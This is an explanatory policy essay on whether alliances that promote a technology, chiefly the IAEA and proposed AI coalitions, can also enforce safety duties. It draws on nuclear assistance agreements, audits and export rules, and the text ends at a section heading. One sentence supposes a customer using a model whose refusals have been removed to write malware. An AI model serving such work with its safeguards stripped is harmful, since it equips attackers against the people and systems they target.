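# Can alliances that promote a technology also enforce safety obligations?

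## When is a safety condition in a promotion alliance binding?

Many international bodies that exist to spread a technology attach duties to the help they give. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in the 1950s, helps states obtain reactors, fuel and training for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities, buys vaccines for poorer countries. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, shares crop seed. Governments have recently begun to form similar groups for artificial intelligence (AI), and some policy researchers hope these groups could make safe conduct a condition of joining. But enforcing a safety rule usually means refusing the technology or taking it back, which conflicts with a body's purpose of spreading it.

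In 1967 Iran asked the IAEA to help it get enriched uranium and plutonium for a five-megawatt research reactor in Tehran. The Agency agreed, and the United States supplied the material. Iran signed an agreement, published in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1970), in which it promised not to use the reactor for any military purpose and to run it by the Agency's health and safety standards.

Iran went to the Agency again in 1988, for 115.8 kilograms of uranium from Argentina, enriched to about 19.9 per cent. The United Nations' *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government of Iran* (1990) set new terms that were demanding on paper. At least sixty days before any fuel reached the country, Iran had to submit a detailed safety analysis covering everything from loading and testing the reactor to storing the fuel afterwards. The Agency would consent to the start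 of these operations only once it had judged the precautions adequate, and Iran needed its consent again for any substantial change of procedure.

The terms loosen after the start. The Agency could send safety missions to give advice, but ordinarily only with Iran's agreement. In 1967 the penalty clause covered a breach of any part of the agreement, but in 1988 the drafters tied it to the article on weapons and safeguards (the IAEA's accounting and inspection measures for detecting diversion of nuclear material to weapons), so its plain wording leaves out the safety annex. An Agency lawyer could probably argue that the clause still covers safety, because that article carries over rights from the Agency's Statute, including the right to insist on health and safety measures.

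It is hard to tell whether the safety condition worked. A few years later the IAEA reported that it had helped with the purchase and that a new safety analysis was in preparation. The reactor was still running on its original fuel, a few hours a day at under two megawatts. The condition may have kept new fuel out of the core until the analysis was done, or the delay may have been ordinary, because Iran was modernising the reactor's instruments at the same time. The later dispute over Iran's programme was about weapons, and Iran did not comply with most of the UN Security Council's demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

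The IAEA, which decided all this, was founded partly to promote atomic energy, so it was not a neutral inspector. Its Statute gives it the aims of speeding up and widening the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and of ensuring, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Safety standards appear in the next article, among the things the Agency has authority to do.

### Terms

A *promotion mandate* is a body's formal task of spreading the use of a technology. The IAEA has one, and national governments are creating them for AI. For example, the US Commerce Department is setting up a center that the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) page describes as the main national gateway for exporting American "SI", the administration's current word for AI. A *safety function* is the work of setting, checking or enforcing limits that prevent harm from a technology.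 A body with both, such as the IAEA, has a *dual mandate*.

An *access-sharing alliance* is a group of states, companies or funders that gives members or recipients access to a technology they could not easily get alone. Gavi does this for vaccines and CGIAR does it for crop varieties.

A *deployment-first coalition* is an access-sharing alliance whose founding texts promote adoption, investment and supply and impose few or no safety duties. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, is the clearest current example. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (ITIF, 2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. A further statement from June 2026 commits its signatories to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex,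 2026).

### Four questions

A safety condition can be called "binding" because it is law, because somebody enforces it, or merely because everyone takes it seriously. Four questions distinguish these meanings.

1. Is there a written duty with legal force?
2. Does someone other than the bound party check it?
3. Does breach cost anything?
4. Is the decision to impose that cost free of those rewarded for spreading the technology?

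Whether a safety condition is legally binding depends largely on the verb used. In the 1988 annex, Iran "shall apply" the Agency's basic radiation standards, but it only "shall endeavour" to ensure the conditions recommended in the Agency's codes of practice, so it could try and fail without breaching that commitment. The *Pax Silica Declaration* uses the same verb for its main offer, that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Even the offer of access is therefore a statement of intent, regardless of any conditions on it.

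A self-report does not count as checking unless someone with access to the facts reads it and can contradict it. The sixty-day safety analysis counts, because the reactor could not start until Agency staff were satisfied.

How much a penalty hurts a recipient depends on the recipient's *outside option*, meaning what it can get elsewhere if the alliance refuses or withdraws access. Losing a fuel supplier hurts a state that has only one much more than a state that has three. A penalty that looks severe in the text can therefore have little effect, and its effect can weaken over time even if the text doesn't change.

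Unlike most ordinary regulators, most promotion alliances have the same body promote the technology and decide whether to penalize recipients who break safety conditions. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors both approves assistance and decides whether to cut it off. The Board won't necessarily be lenient, but penalizing a recipient also sets back the Board's own programme, so its enforcement decisions are at best partly independent of its interest in promotion.

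A duty can pass the test on all four questions and still be useless if the rule is a bad one. States also keep many rules that would fail the test. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give the example of standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering. They note that many states, including some that are not full members, adopt these standards because they see them as in their own interest. The four questions matter most when interest and duty conflict, which for a safety rule is usually when compliance would delay a launch.

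### An invented agreement

Suppose a coalition of ten governments and two AI companies offers a health ministry a medical model that sorts patients in rural clinics by urgency. The coalition runs the model in its own data centre and pays for the first three years. In return, the ministry signs a contract with three safety promises: it shall test the model on a thousand local cases before launch, keep a nurse in charge of every decision, and send the coalition a yearly report on errors. If the ministry breaks a promise, the coalition's steering committee "may review the partnership". The committee tells its funders every quarter how many clinics the model has reached.

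The safety condition is a written duty because the document is a contract and the verb is "shall". If the parties had signed a memorandum of understanding instead, the same wording would probably have no legal force.

The ministry writes its own report, and nobody else checks the errors. This omission is strange because the coalition hosts the model and so already has records of the model's output for each clinic. The coalition could start checking immediately if the contract assigned someone the task.

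Breaking the condition has almost no consequences, since it leads only to a review meeting. The coalition has a stronger penalty available because it hosts the model and can end the ministry's access, an arrangement called *revocable access*. It could not do that if the ministry had downloaded the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, since anyone with a copy can run the model. But switching off a triage system would leave patients worse off, and no committee would do it over a late report. The coalition might actually use a smaller penalty, such as allowing no new clinics until the tests are complete.

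The committee's decision is also not independent, because imposing even the small penalty would reduce the number it reports to its funders.

The contract gets a yes on one of the four questions, though it would still look credible in a public announcement. A redraft could do better if an outside auditor read the records, a missed test automatically froze expansion, and a panel with fixed terms and its own budget decided when to lift the freeze. It would then get three yeses and a "partly", because the ten governments would still appoint the panel. The extra clauses would fill perhaps a page. The main drawback is that the coalition would reach fewer clinics in its first year, and a rival with looser terms might reach them instead.

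### Who is bound

Even the redraft binds only the ministry. The companies that built the model promised nothing about it, although they are the ones who could fix it. A ministry can test the model and report that it misreads a local dialect, but cannot retrain it. Conditions can apply to the recipient, the supplier or the alliance itself, and even a binding condition does little good if it applies to a party that cannot prevent the harm.

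Under the IAEA's Statute, the supplier's main duty is to supply. A member that has made nuclear material available must deliver it on the Agency's request "without delay", and has no right to choose which project receives it. In AI, national governments have so far imposed restrictions on suppliers more readily than alliances have. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo, and requiring licences for five more countries. A licence requirement makes checking easier because the seller needs permission before the sale. The department is also setting up the export gateway, so it too combines promotion and control, though the control concerns who gets the chips and has little to do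 with what they run.

Safety duties on the alliance itself are the easiest to forget. The IAEA must protect the material it stores against the weather, theft, sabotage and seizure, and its inspectors must check that its own operations comply with the health and safety measures it prescribes to others. The Agency's Statute makes these duties legally binding, but the inspectors are the Agency's own staff and the Statute sets no penalty if the Agency lapses. An AI alliance that hosted models for its members would be in the same position. A security failure in its data centre could do more damage than a careless recipient, so someone outside the alliance would have to monitor it.

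### Safety, security and non-proliferation

Iran's 1967 agreement sets three kinds of condition in three successive articles. Article III required any shipment that Iran arranged to go by a licensed carrier or with a responsible person in attendance, mainly to prevent loss or theft. Article IV bans military use, and Article V applies the health and safety measures. Iran could have complied with any one of these while breaking the other two.

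Here, a *safety condition* is a duty to prevent harm, which a party must meet to receive or keep access to the technology. A *security condition* is a duty to prevent theft, diversion or resale of the technology. A *non-proliferation condition* aims to stop the technology from spreading into weapons programmes, usually through security measures and a promise about how it will be used.

AI policy often confuses security with safety, perhaps because "trusted" and "secure" sound like "safe". But guarding chips against resale does not make the models running on them safe. Suppose a data centre buys a thousand advanced chips and promises never to resell them. It keeps that promise, and an inspector who counts the chips every quarter always finds a thousand. Meanwhile, one customer is using the chips to run a lending model that wrongly turns down applicants, and another is using them to write malware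 with a model whose refusals have been removed.

The confusion is understandable, because security can support safety. A company that keeps its model's weights secure can continue to correct the model and can cut off a dangerous user, but it loses both powers once somebody copies the weights. Security supports safety only if the company uses these powers, and a security condition does not oblige it to.

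Current agreements focus mostly on security. In November 2026 ten governments, including the United States, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Of those two terms, only "misuse" could be read to cover some safety harms.

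### How the question reached AI policy

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international public-private partnership that would acquire or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them to societies the market serves badly. They modelled it on three older institutions: Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel. Their interest in Gavi was mainly in its buying power, particularly its bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination programmes in low-income countries.

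Their second, more speculative purpose was to use membership, and the safe technology that came with it, as an incentive for countries to join a regime with stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The IAEA offers the same bargain for nuclear technology.

Ho and colleagues saw two main difficulties. First, poorer societies need infrastructure, education and local businesses able to use the technology, as well as access to it, so a Collaborative might be a poor way to promote development. Second, sharing could spread dual-use technology, which has both civilian and harmful uses. A general-purpose model useful enough to share may also be capable enough to be dangerous, and people can copy it. Vaccines pose this problem far less, so Gavi is a better guide to buying the technology than to controlling it.

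The proposed answers to the dual-use problem include a clear mandate, restrictions on the movement of model weights, the exclusion of states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, and participation in a governance regime as a precondition of membership. The last two apply at the point of entry, as the IAEA's consent did for the Tehran reactor. A member that joins in good standing, receives the model and then relaxes its rules is a harder case. Whether the safety condition is binding then depends mostly on the questions about cost and who decides.

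Ho and colleagues partly answer the question of who decides whether a state has met a safety condition. They gave the job of setting standards and monitoring compliance to a separate body, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", and suggested that states might have to take part in it to get the Collaborative's technology. The Collaborative would then control the technology, while the other body judged states' conduct. The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, made a similar distinction in its review of proposals for international AI institutions. The review treats distributing benefits and enforcing restrictions as two of seven separate models, and lists the IAEA as an example of both.

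## How does the IAEA tie duties to nuclear assistance?

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. The Soviet Union and Britain had already tested bombs, so secrecy no longer offered much protection. The policy that grew out of the speech, "Atoms for Peace", offered other countries help with nuclear technology in return for keeping its use peaceful.

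Governments signed the IAEA's Statute in October 1956. The Agency keeps its help from being used for military purposes mainly through contracts. A state that wants help signs an agreement that sets out its duties.

### From request to penalty

Articles XI and XII of the IAEA's Statute set out the sequence for nuclear assistance. A state explains its project to the Board of Governors, the Agency's 35-member policy-making body. The Agency may send experts to examine the project. Before approving it, the Board must give "due consideration" to matters including the project's usefulness, the state's inability to get the money or equipment by itself, the needs of poorer regions, and the adequacy of the proposed health and safety standards. Weak safety plans count against a project but do not rule it out.

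After approval the state signs an agreement that must contain two promises. It will not use the help for any military purpose, and it will submit the project to the safeguards in Article XII. Safety is not a separate promise, but it comes in through Article XII, because the drafters put safety checks and weapons checks together under the heading "Agency safeguards", a wider use of the word than today's. For an assisted project the Agency may, as far as relevant:

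- examine the design of reactors and other specialised equipment, and approve it on grounds of peaceful use, safety and ease of inspection;
- require the recipient to follow any health and safety measures the Agency prescribes;
- demand operating records and progress reports;
- approve the method for reprocessing used fuel, and require the state to deposit surplus bomb-usable material with the Agency;
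- send inspectors, with access at all times to the relevant places, data and people;
- suspend or end the help and take back material and equipment, if the state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time.

Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees there was a breach, it must call on the state to correct it and must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board may also cut off help and ask for material back, but it is not required to do either. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may suspend a persistent violator's membership by a two-thirds majority, but only if the Board recommends it. A state cannot escape its project agreements by leaving the Agency.

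On paper, a recipient that ignores radiation rules could lose its fuel through the same procedure as one that diverts the fuel to a bomb.

Article III.C bars the Agency from making assistance subject to political, economic, military or other conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. The clause protects recipients from the foreign policy of the large donors, and it later became an argument against conditions that had little to do with foreign policy.

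### States that ask for nothing

Under Article III.A.6, the Agency's safety standards are binding only on its own operations and on operations that use material, services, equipment or information it has provided. It can apply them elsewhere only if a state asks. A state that buys a reactor directly from a manufacturer can therefore treat the standards as advice, although its regulator may write them into national law and the seller may set its own terms. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to report to one another on the safety of their power reactors, but it provides no inspectors.

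Safeguards against weapons use were at first limited in the same way, since Article III.A.5 covers only assisted projects and those where the parties ask for checks. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, removed this limit for most of the world. Article III of the treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A state normally does this through a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, under which it declares its material and the Agency verifies the declaration. The agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the state joining the treaty. Article IV gives parties a right to take part in the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.

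The treaty separated the duty to accept inspections from assistance, so a government that turns down every Agency project must still allow inspections. Governments have never made a comparable change for safety, and the Agency's safeguards work is much larger in scale than its safety work. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

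### What survives in the standard contract

Few states now get reactor fuel through the Agency as Iran did. Most of the Agency's help goes through the technical cooperation programme, which provides experts, training and equipment. The programme still follows the IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979). In November 2025 the G-77 and China (2025), the developing countries' bloc, quoted these rules to the Board's technical cooperation committee as established practice.

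The 1979 rules lean towards promotion. Their primary objective is to speed up the contribution of atomic energy by "facilitating... free access" to its peaceful uses. Every member state is eligible, and the requesting government defines the "nature, extent and scope" of the help it gets. Every Agency department is responsible for the programme's success, presumably including the department that runs inspections.

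The IAEA's safety standards apply "where relevant" to any operation that uses its assistance. Safeguards apply only to assistance in four sensitive areas: enriching uranium, reprocessing used fuel, producing heavy water (which some reactors use to make plutonium from ordinary uranium), and handling plutonium. The assistance must also make a "substantial contribution" to the project, which staff judge case by case. Conferences and published information are exempt, and fellowships normally are too. The safety duty therefore covers far more projects, but the rules don't require anyone to decide in advance how to check compliance with it.

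Each recipient must also sign a contract before any help arrives. Under the standard contract, the IAEA's *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*, the government "shall apply" the Agency's safety standards, including later revisions, to any operation that uses the help. This makes the otherwise advisory standards a legal duty.

The form provides much less for checking. It applies the Agency's Article XII rights only to ensure that the assistance stays peaceful, and only through a safeguards agreement. Its safety article doesn't provide for inspectors, reports or an approval step. Once equipment clears customs, the government owns it and has "full and exclusive responsibility" for its use, storage and disposal. The government must maintain the equipment properly and keep its use peaceful. Disputes can go to arbitration. The Agency may still have wider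 powers under the Statute, but the form doesn't apply them to safety. Iran's 1988 agreement was much stricter and required consent before reactor operations.

### What the auditors found

The best outside account of the programme is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress. The United States paid about a quarter of the programme's budget. In 2007 the programme spent over $93 million in 122 countries and territories, with 28 per cent going to human health, 13 per cent to food and agriculture, and less than 4 per cent to nuclear power. Typical projects controlled tsetse flies or bred better crops, so the worst plausible outcome for most of them was a badly run clinic or a lost radiation source.

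The auditors compared the list of recipients with several lists of states that had not accepted particular obligations.

| Recipients | Period | Help received |
|---|---|---|
| 17 states and territories with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | 2007 | $6.7 million |
| 62 states and territories with no additional protocol in force | 2007 | $43.2 million |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT | 1997–2007 | $24.6 million |
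| Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the US listed as sponsors of terrorism | 1997–2007 | $55.7 million |

An *additional protocol* gives inspectors wider information and access to look for activities a state has not declared. States choose whether to accept one, but a safeguards agreement is compulsory for NPT parties without nuclear weapons. Of the seventeen recipients without a safeguards agreement, thirteen were NPT parties past their deadline, most by more than ten years.

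Agency officials told GAO that the Statute did not require states to have either agreement to receive help, and that staff could not add this requirement without a decision by member states. The head of the programme said "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries", and thought it more important to engage as many countries as possible than to exclude some on political grounds. US State Department officials also thought that limiting help to states with safeguards agreements might conflict with the Statute.

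That reading of Article III.C seems too generous to the recipients. The article forbids only conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. Peaceful use is one of the Statute's two aims, so requiring recipients to keep a promise to accept inspections does not seem incompatible with it. The obstacle was probably political. When the auditors suggested that the Agency share more information about proposed projects with donors, the State Department replied that the Board was unlikely to agree and that many members would call the change inconsistent with the Statute.

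Agency officials defended the policy by arguing that the benefits keep countries involved in the Agency, including in safeguards. A poor state with no reactor also has little to inspect, and withdrawing its cancer project because it lacks a safeguards agreement would harm patients. The number of states without agreements fell even without a rule making them a condition of assistance. By 2024 only three NPT parties still lacked one, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. It is hard to know whether generosity, diplomacy or persistence contributed most to the decline.

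The Agency has also been lax about its own contract. Under the 1979 rules, it must conclude an agreement with a government before it provides help. The IAEA (2024) lists 146 of its 177 members as having a supplementary agreement, and many of those without one are donors such as Germany and Japan. But at least a dozen states that appear as recipients in the 2007 figures have agreements dated after 2007 or are missing from the list. Yemen, which received about $1.2 million that year, is missing, while Chad's agreement dates from 2011 and Eritrea's from 2019. This mismatch suggests that the agreement imposing the safety duty was not always in place when the equipment arrived. It does not prove a breach in every case, because some of this help may have come through regional projects or under older agreements.

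Donors had little information about proposed projects. US national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals for weapons risks between 1998 and 2006, but had only the title for 97 per cent of them. They raised possible concerns about 43, and the Agency approved at least 34 of those. The Agency's own safeguards department began reviewing proposals in 2004, but it keeps the results confidential and would not tell GAO even how many it had flagged.

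GAO's audit contains little about safety. GAO had planned to assess whether the projects made nuclear installations safer, but it dropped the question because the Agency did not let it interview the officials in charge. The programme's own indicators counted things like new partnerships and paid-up contributions, and left out results such as how many new safety regulations a country had adopted. The projects may have been safe, so this lack of information isn't evidence that the safety standards failed. But when neither donors nor auditors can see the results of a condition, it depends heavily on the goodwill of the people running the projects.

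### Iran, Syria and the power to say no

In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with a project called "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The project was for the heavy-water reactor near Arak, which Iran said would make medical isotopes. Reactors of this type can also make plutonium for weapons. The Agency's staff approved the proposal, but the Board turned it down after the United States and other members objected.

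Iran's request for safety advice on its Arak reactor is a difficult case for the view that one body should handle both safety and weapons control. If Iran was going to build the reactor anyway, the advice would have made an accident less likely, but it would also have helped Iran complete a reactor that could supply material for a bomb. The Board put weapons concerns first and refused the request. That was probably right, but it did nothing to protect people living near Arak from an accident.

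Stopping help that had already begun took much longer. The Board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, but Agency projects there continued for another seventeen months. In December 2006 the Security Council banned Agency help to Iran connected with sensitive nuclear work. The following February the Director General listed 22 projects that would stop or go ahead only case by case. The Statute already allowed the Board to suspend help if a state did not correct a breach within a reasonable time, but the projects were cut only after the Security Council acted.

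The penalty was small as well. Iran received about $15.6 million through the programme from 1997 to 2007, or roughly $1.4 million a year, which is very little compared with the cost of an enrichment programme. The most important help may have been three projects for the power plant at Bushehr. The State Department concluded that the United States and other responsible members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, would have refused to transfer the same technology to Iran directly.

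In November 2008, however, the Board approved Syria's request for a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while the Agency was investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. Several countries had called approval "wholly inappropriate" while Syria was not cooperating fully. The Director General, who was responsible for the investigation, said it would be inappropriate to block the project before the claims had been verified. The United States let the project proceed after assurances of close monitoring.

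The Director General's concern was reasonable, because a body that withdraws help on suspicion alone gives states a reason to distrust its inspectors. But Syria was already failing to cooperate, which is a breach whether or not the underlying claim is verified. A body with no assistance programme to run could have asked Syria to give inspectors access before receiving help.

### Does the help feed weapons programmes?

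Researchers have long disagreed about whether civilian nuclear help leads to bombs. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help builds up trained people and equipment, which makes a later weapons programme look cheaper and more feasible. The effect extended to help that looks innocent, such as training scientists.

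Those agreements were mostly between governments. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined the Agency's own programme. It found that states receiving technical cooperation related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that make and handle reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The main problem with both findings is that the causation may be reversed, since a government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to ask for training in fuel chemistry. Statistical controls for threats, wealth and alliances reduce this problem, but they cannot account for a government's secret plans. The narrower result is more believable, because a fruit-fly project has no obvious route to a weapon. It suggests that the 1979 rules were right to single out sensitive areas, but perhaps defined them too narrowly. Laboratory officials told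 GAO that knowledge of ordinary power reactors, which is outside the four areas, could help a state design a reactor for making plutonium.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. It studied countries with nuclear energy programmes, a different group from those that received help, and found the link to weapons overstated. An energy programme makes a state more capable of building a bomb, but it also draws outside attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover. It also gives the state more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations depend on foreign fuel and parts.

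These findings can all be true, because help can raise the risk early, when a state is acquiring skills, while a large civilian industry can lower it later by creating dependence. The source of that dependence matters for conditions on assistance. A power station needs fuel for decades, so its supplier keeps some influence over the owner. The technical cooperation programme mostly provides training and instruments, which a supplier cannot withdraw once it has delivered them. The Agency did not systematically track whether its former fellows still worked on peaceful projects.

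The State Department told GAO that none of the projects in the four listed states had been shown to have contributed to a weapons programme. GAO replied that this did not prove they hadn't, because anyone outside the Agency could see so little. The published information could not have settled the question.

### The fuel bank

The IAEA's fuel bank is its clearest attempt to set conditions before it provides assistance. The bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The Board approved it in 2010, and it received its first fuel in 2019. It is meant to give countries with power reactors a backup if their fuel supply is cut off, so that they do not need their own enrichment plants. Those plants are a serious weapons risk because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

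A member state must meet three conditions to buy from the bank. Its supply of fuel for a power reactor must have been disrupted, and it must be unable to replace that fuel through the market, another government or any other means. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Finally, the Agency must have found no diversion of declared material in its latest safeguards report, and no safeguards question about the state can be pending before the Board.

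The last condition is much stricter than anything in the technical cooperation programme, because an open safeguards issue disqualifies a state without any vote to punish it. Under such a rule, Syria would have had to wait in 2008. None of the three conditions concerns safety, although fuel supplied by the Agency would still come under the Statute's safety provisions. The bank's weakness is that it is a last resort, so a state with a reliable commercial supplier will never need it and loses nothing by failing the test. The states with most to gain from the bank are those that worry about losing their suppliers for political reasons, and some of them will also have open safeguards issues.

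### Safety and safeguards under the four questions

Recipients owe both duties under the same Statute, and often under the same contract, but the duties do very differently on the four-part test.

| | Safety | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Written duty with legal force? | Yes, for operations using Agency help | Yes, and for NPT parties without nuclear weapons it covers all their peaceful nuclear material |
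| Does someone else check? | Rarely, outside reactor and fuel projects | Yes, while the state lets inspectors in |
| Does breach cost anything? | Possible on paper, no clear example | Sometimes, mostly through other bodies |
| Is the decision free of the promoters? | No | Partly |

Safety and weapons duties differ most in how they are checked. The Statute gives safety and weapons inspectors identical rights of access, but governments built a permanent inspection system only for weapons. Even that system can lose access. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its Board in November that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities but that full inspections had not resumed. *El OIEA denuncia que lleva más de un año sin verificar* (Rey Maté, 2026) later reported the Agency as saying that it had been unable to verify Iran's programme for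 more than a year. Losing access for weapons inspections at least triggers an alarm, but it is not obvious who outside the country would notice if a hospital stopped following the Agency's radiation standards on a donated machine.

Cutting off assistance to punish poor safety also tends to be self-defeating, because it would often cancel the training meant to improve safety. In 2007 about 13 per cent of the programme's money went to radiation, transport and installation safety, and the EU (2026) counted safety and security among its largest areas of spending in 2025. Suspending help over weapons does not have this drawback, which may partly explain why the restrictions in the 2009 audit all concerned proliferation. The Agency could withhold new equipment while continuing safety training, but the standard contract does not provide for this.

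No fully independent body judges compliance with either duty. The Board decides most matters by simple majority, and many of its 35 members receive assistance themselves. Recipients also see enforcement as competing with assistance for money. In 2025, when €69.3 million of projects planned for 2026 were unfunded, the G-77 and China asked the Agency to keep an "adequate balance" between its promotional and non-promotional activities. Even the dues are loosely enforced. The IAEA's accounts for 2024 show that 50 of its 177 members paid nothing into the technical cooperation fund.

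Safeguards are rated "partly" because the Board must report a breach to the Security Council, which has no nuclear projects to protect. A permanent member can veto any penalty, but in 2006 the Council acted on Iran's projects when the Agency had not. The Board must also report safety breaches to the Council, but the Council's job is international peace and security, so it is unlikely to take up a case about a badly shielded radiation source.

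## Do conditions survive when suppliers compete?

Most countries that want a nuclear power station buy it from a foreign company or government, and the seller can add its own conditions to the IAEA's. Sellers compete for orders, so each has a reason to set weaker conditions than its rivals.

Saudi Arabia has invited bids for its first two large reactors from Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). If three of them insisted on intrusive inspections and the fourth didn't, the Saudi government could avoid the inspections by choosing the fourth. A condition is therefore only about as strong as the terms of the least demanding supplier the buyer would seriously consider. But the buyer also weighs price, loans, fuel and politics, so a strict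 supplier can keep its conditions if the rest of its offer outweighs them.

Nuclear exports are a good test of whether conditions survive competition because the trade has few sellers and goes back decades. The disputed conditions mostly concern weapons, so they are better evidence about competition than about reactor safety.

### American law and American policy

The United States makes major nuclear exports only to countries that have signed a *123 agreement* with it. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which gives the agreements their name, requires nine terms. A partner without nuclear weapons must put all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, and anything the United States transfers must stay under safeguards permanently. The partner must keep the material secure and out of military use. It needs American consent to pass the material on, enrich it or reprocess it. If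 it explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of everything it supplied.

None of the nine terms concerns accidents. One contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* points out that safety practice often comes with the sale anyway, because a reactor contract brings decades of training, emergency planning and cooperation between regulators. But the required terms don't oblige the buyer to follow the safety advice it receives.

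A 123 agreement is legally binding, and IAEA inspectors check compliance with its main obligation. The penalty for a violation is weaker than it looks. Another of the Center's contributors calls it unrealistic to expect a violator to return what it has received, let alone a working reactor. Cutting off fuel and spare parts would hurt the violator more, unless another supplier provided them.

The people who decide on these agreements are only partly independent of the promoters. The Secretaries of State and Energy negotiate them, and the Energy Department also finances the American nuclear industry. An agreement that meets all nine terms takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval within 90 days of continuous session, and the President can veto that resolution. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to pursue at least 19 more agreements by the end of 2028, on top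 of the 26 in force, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*. That target gives negotiators less reason to hold out for strict terms.

For the past two decades, American governments have usually asked partners for more than the law requires. They have asked for an additional protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider rights, and sometimes also for a commitment not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Officials call this combination the "gold standard". Only the agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet it, according to Menton (2026), *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*. By contrast, every current partner except Argentina and Brazil has an additional protocol.

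### The exporters' common floor

One exporter's policy achieves little if the others undercut it, so the main nuclear exporters have tried since the 1970s to agree on common terms. Their forum, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 member governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and members can change them only by consensus.

The Group's first guidelines, in 1978, required safeguards only on the exported material or the facility that used it, so a country could import an inspected reactor and run an uninspected plant beside it. In 1992 the members closed this gap by requiring buyers without recognised nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities (Bowen, 2021, *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs*). This restricted trade with the few countries outside the NPT.

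The members allowed two exceptions, for contracts that predated the rule and for exports essential to the safe operation of existing facilities. Russia cited safety to justify sending fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001, so a clause meant to prevent accidents gave it a way around a weapons condition. China joined the Group in 2004 and reportedly declared that its supply of two reactors to Pakistan was an existing arrangement. In 2010 it announced two more at the same site and said the old arrangement covered those too.

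The Group has had less success with the additional protocol. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in 1997, after discoveries in Iraq and North Korea had shown how much ordinary inspections could miss. In 2000 the Group encouraged states to sign one, and in 2005 and 2006 it discussed making this a general condition of supply, but by August 2021 it had still not agreed to do so.

Bowen attributes the deadlock mostly to the members' own interests. Argentina, Brazil and Belarus belonged to the Group and ran reactors, but had no protocol in force, so a strict rule would have cut them off from foreign fuel and parts. China was selling reactors to Pakistan, which had no protocol either. Many developing countries also argued that the condition would violate their right to peaceful nuclear technology under the NPT. Since the Group works by consensus, any member could block the change.

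In 2011 the members did agree to require the protocol for one kind of export, enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer must also belong to the NPT and commit to the IAEA's safety standards, a rare safety condition in these rules. Buyers still waiting for a protocol can qualify through "appropriate safeguards agreements", including a regional arrangement, which lets in Argentina and Brazil through their joint inspection agency. Suppliers seldom sell this technology, so the members adopted the strict rule where they would lose the least business.

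### India and the Emirates

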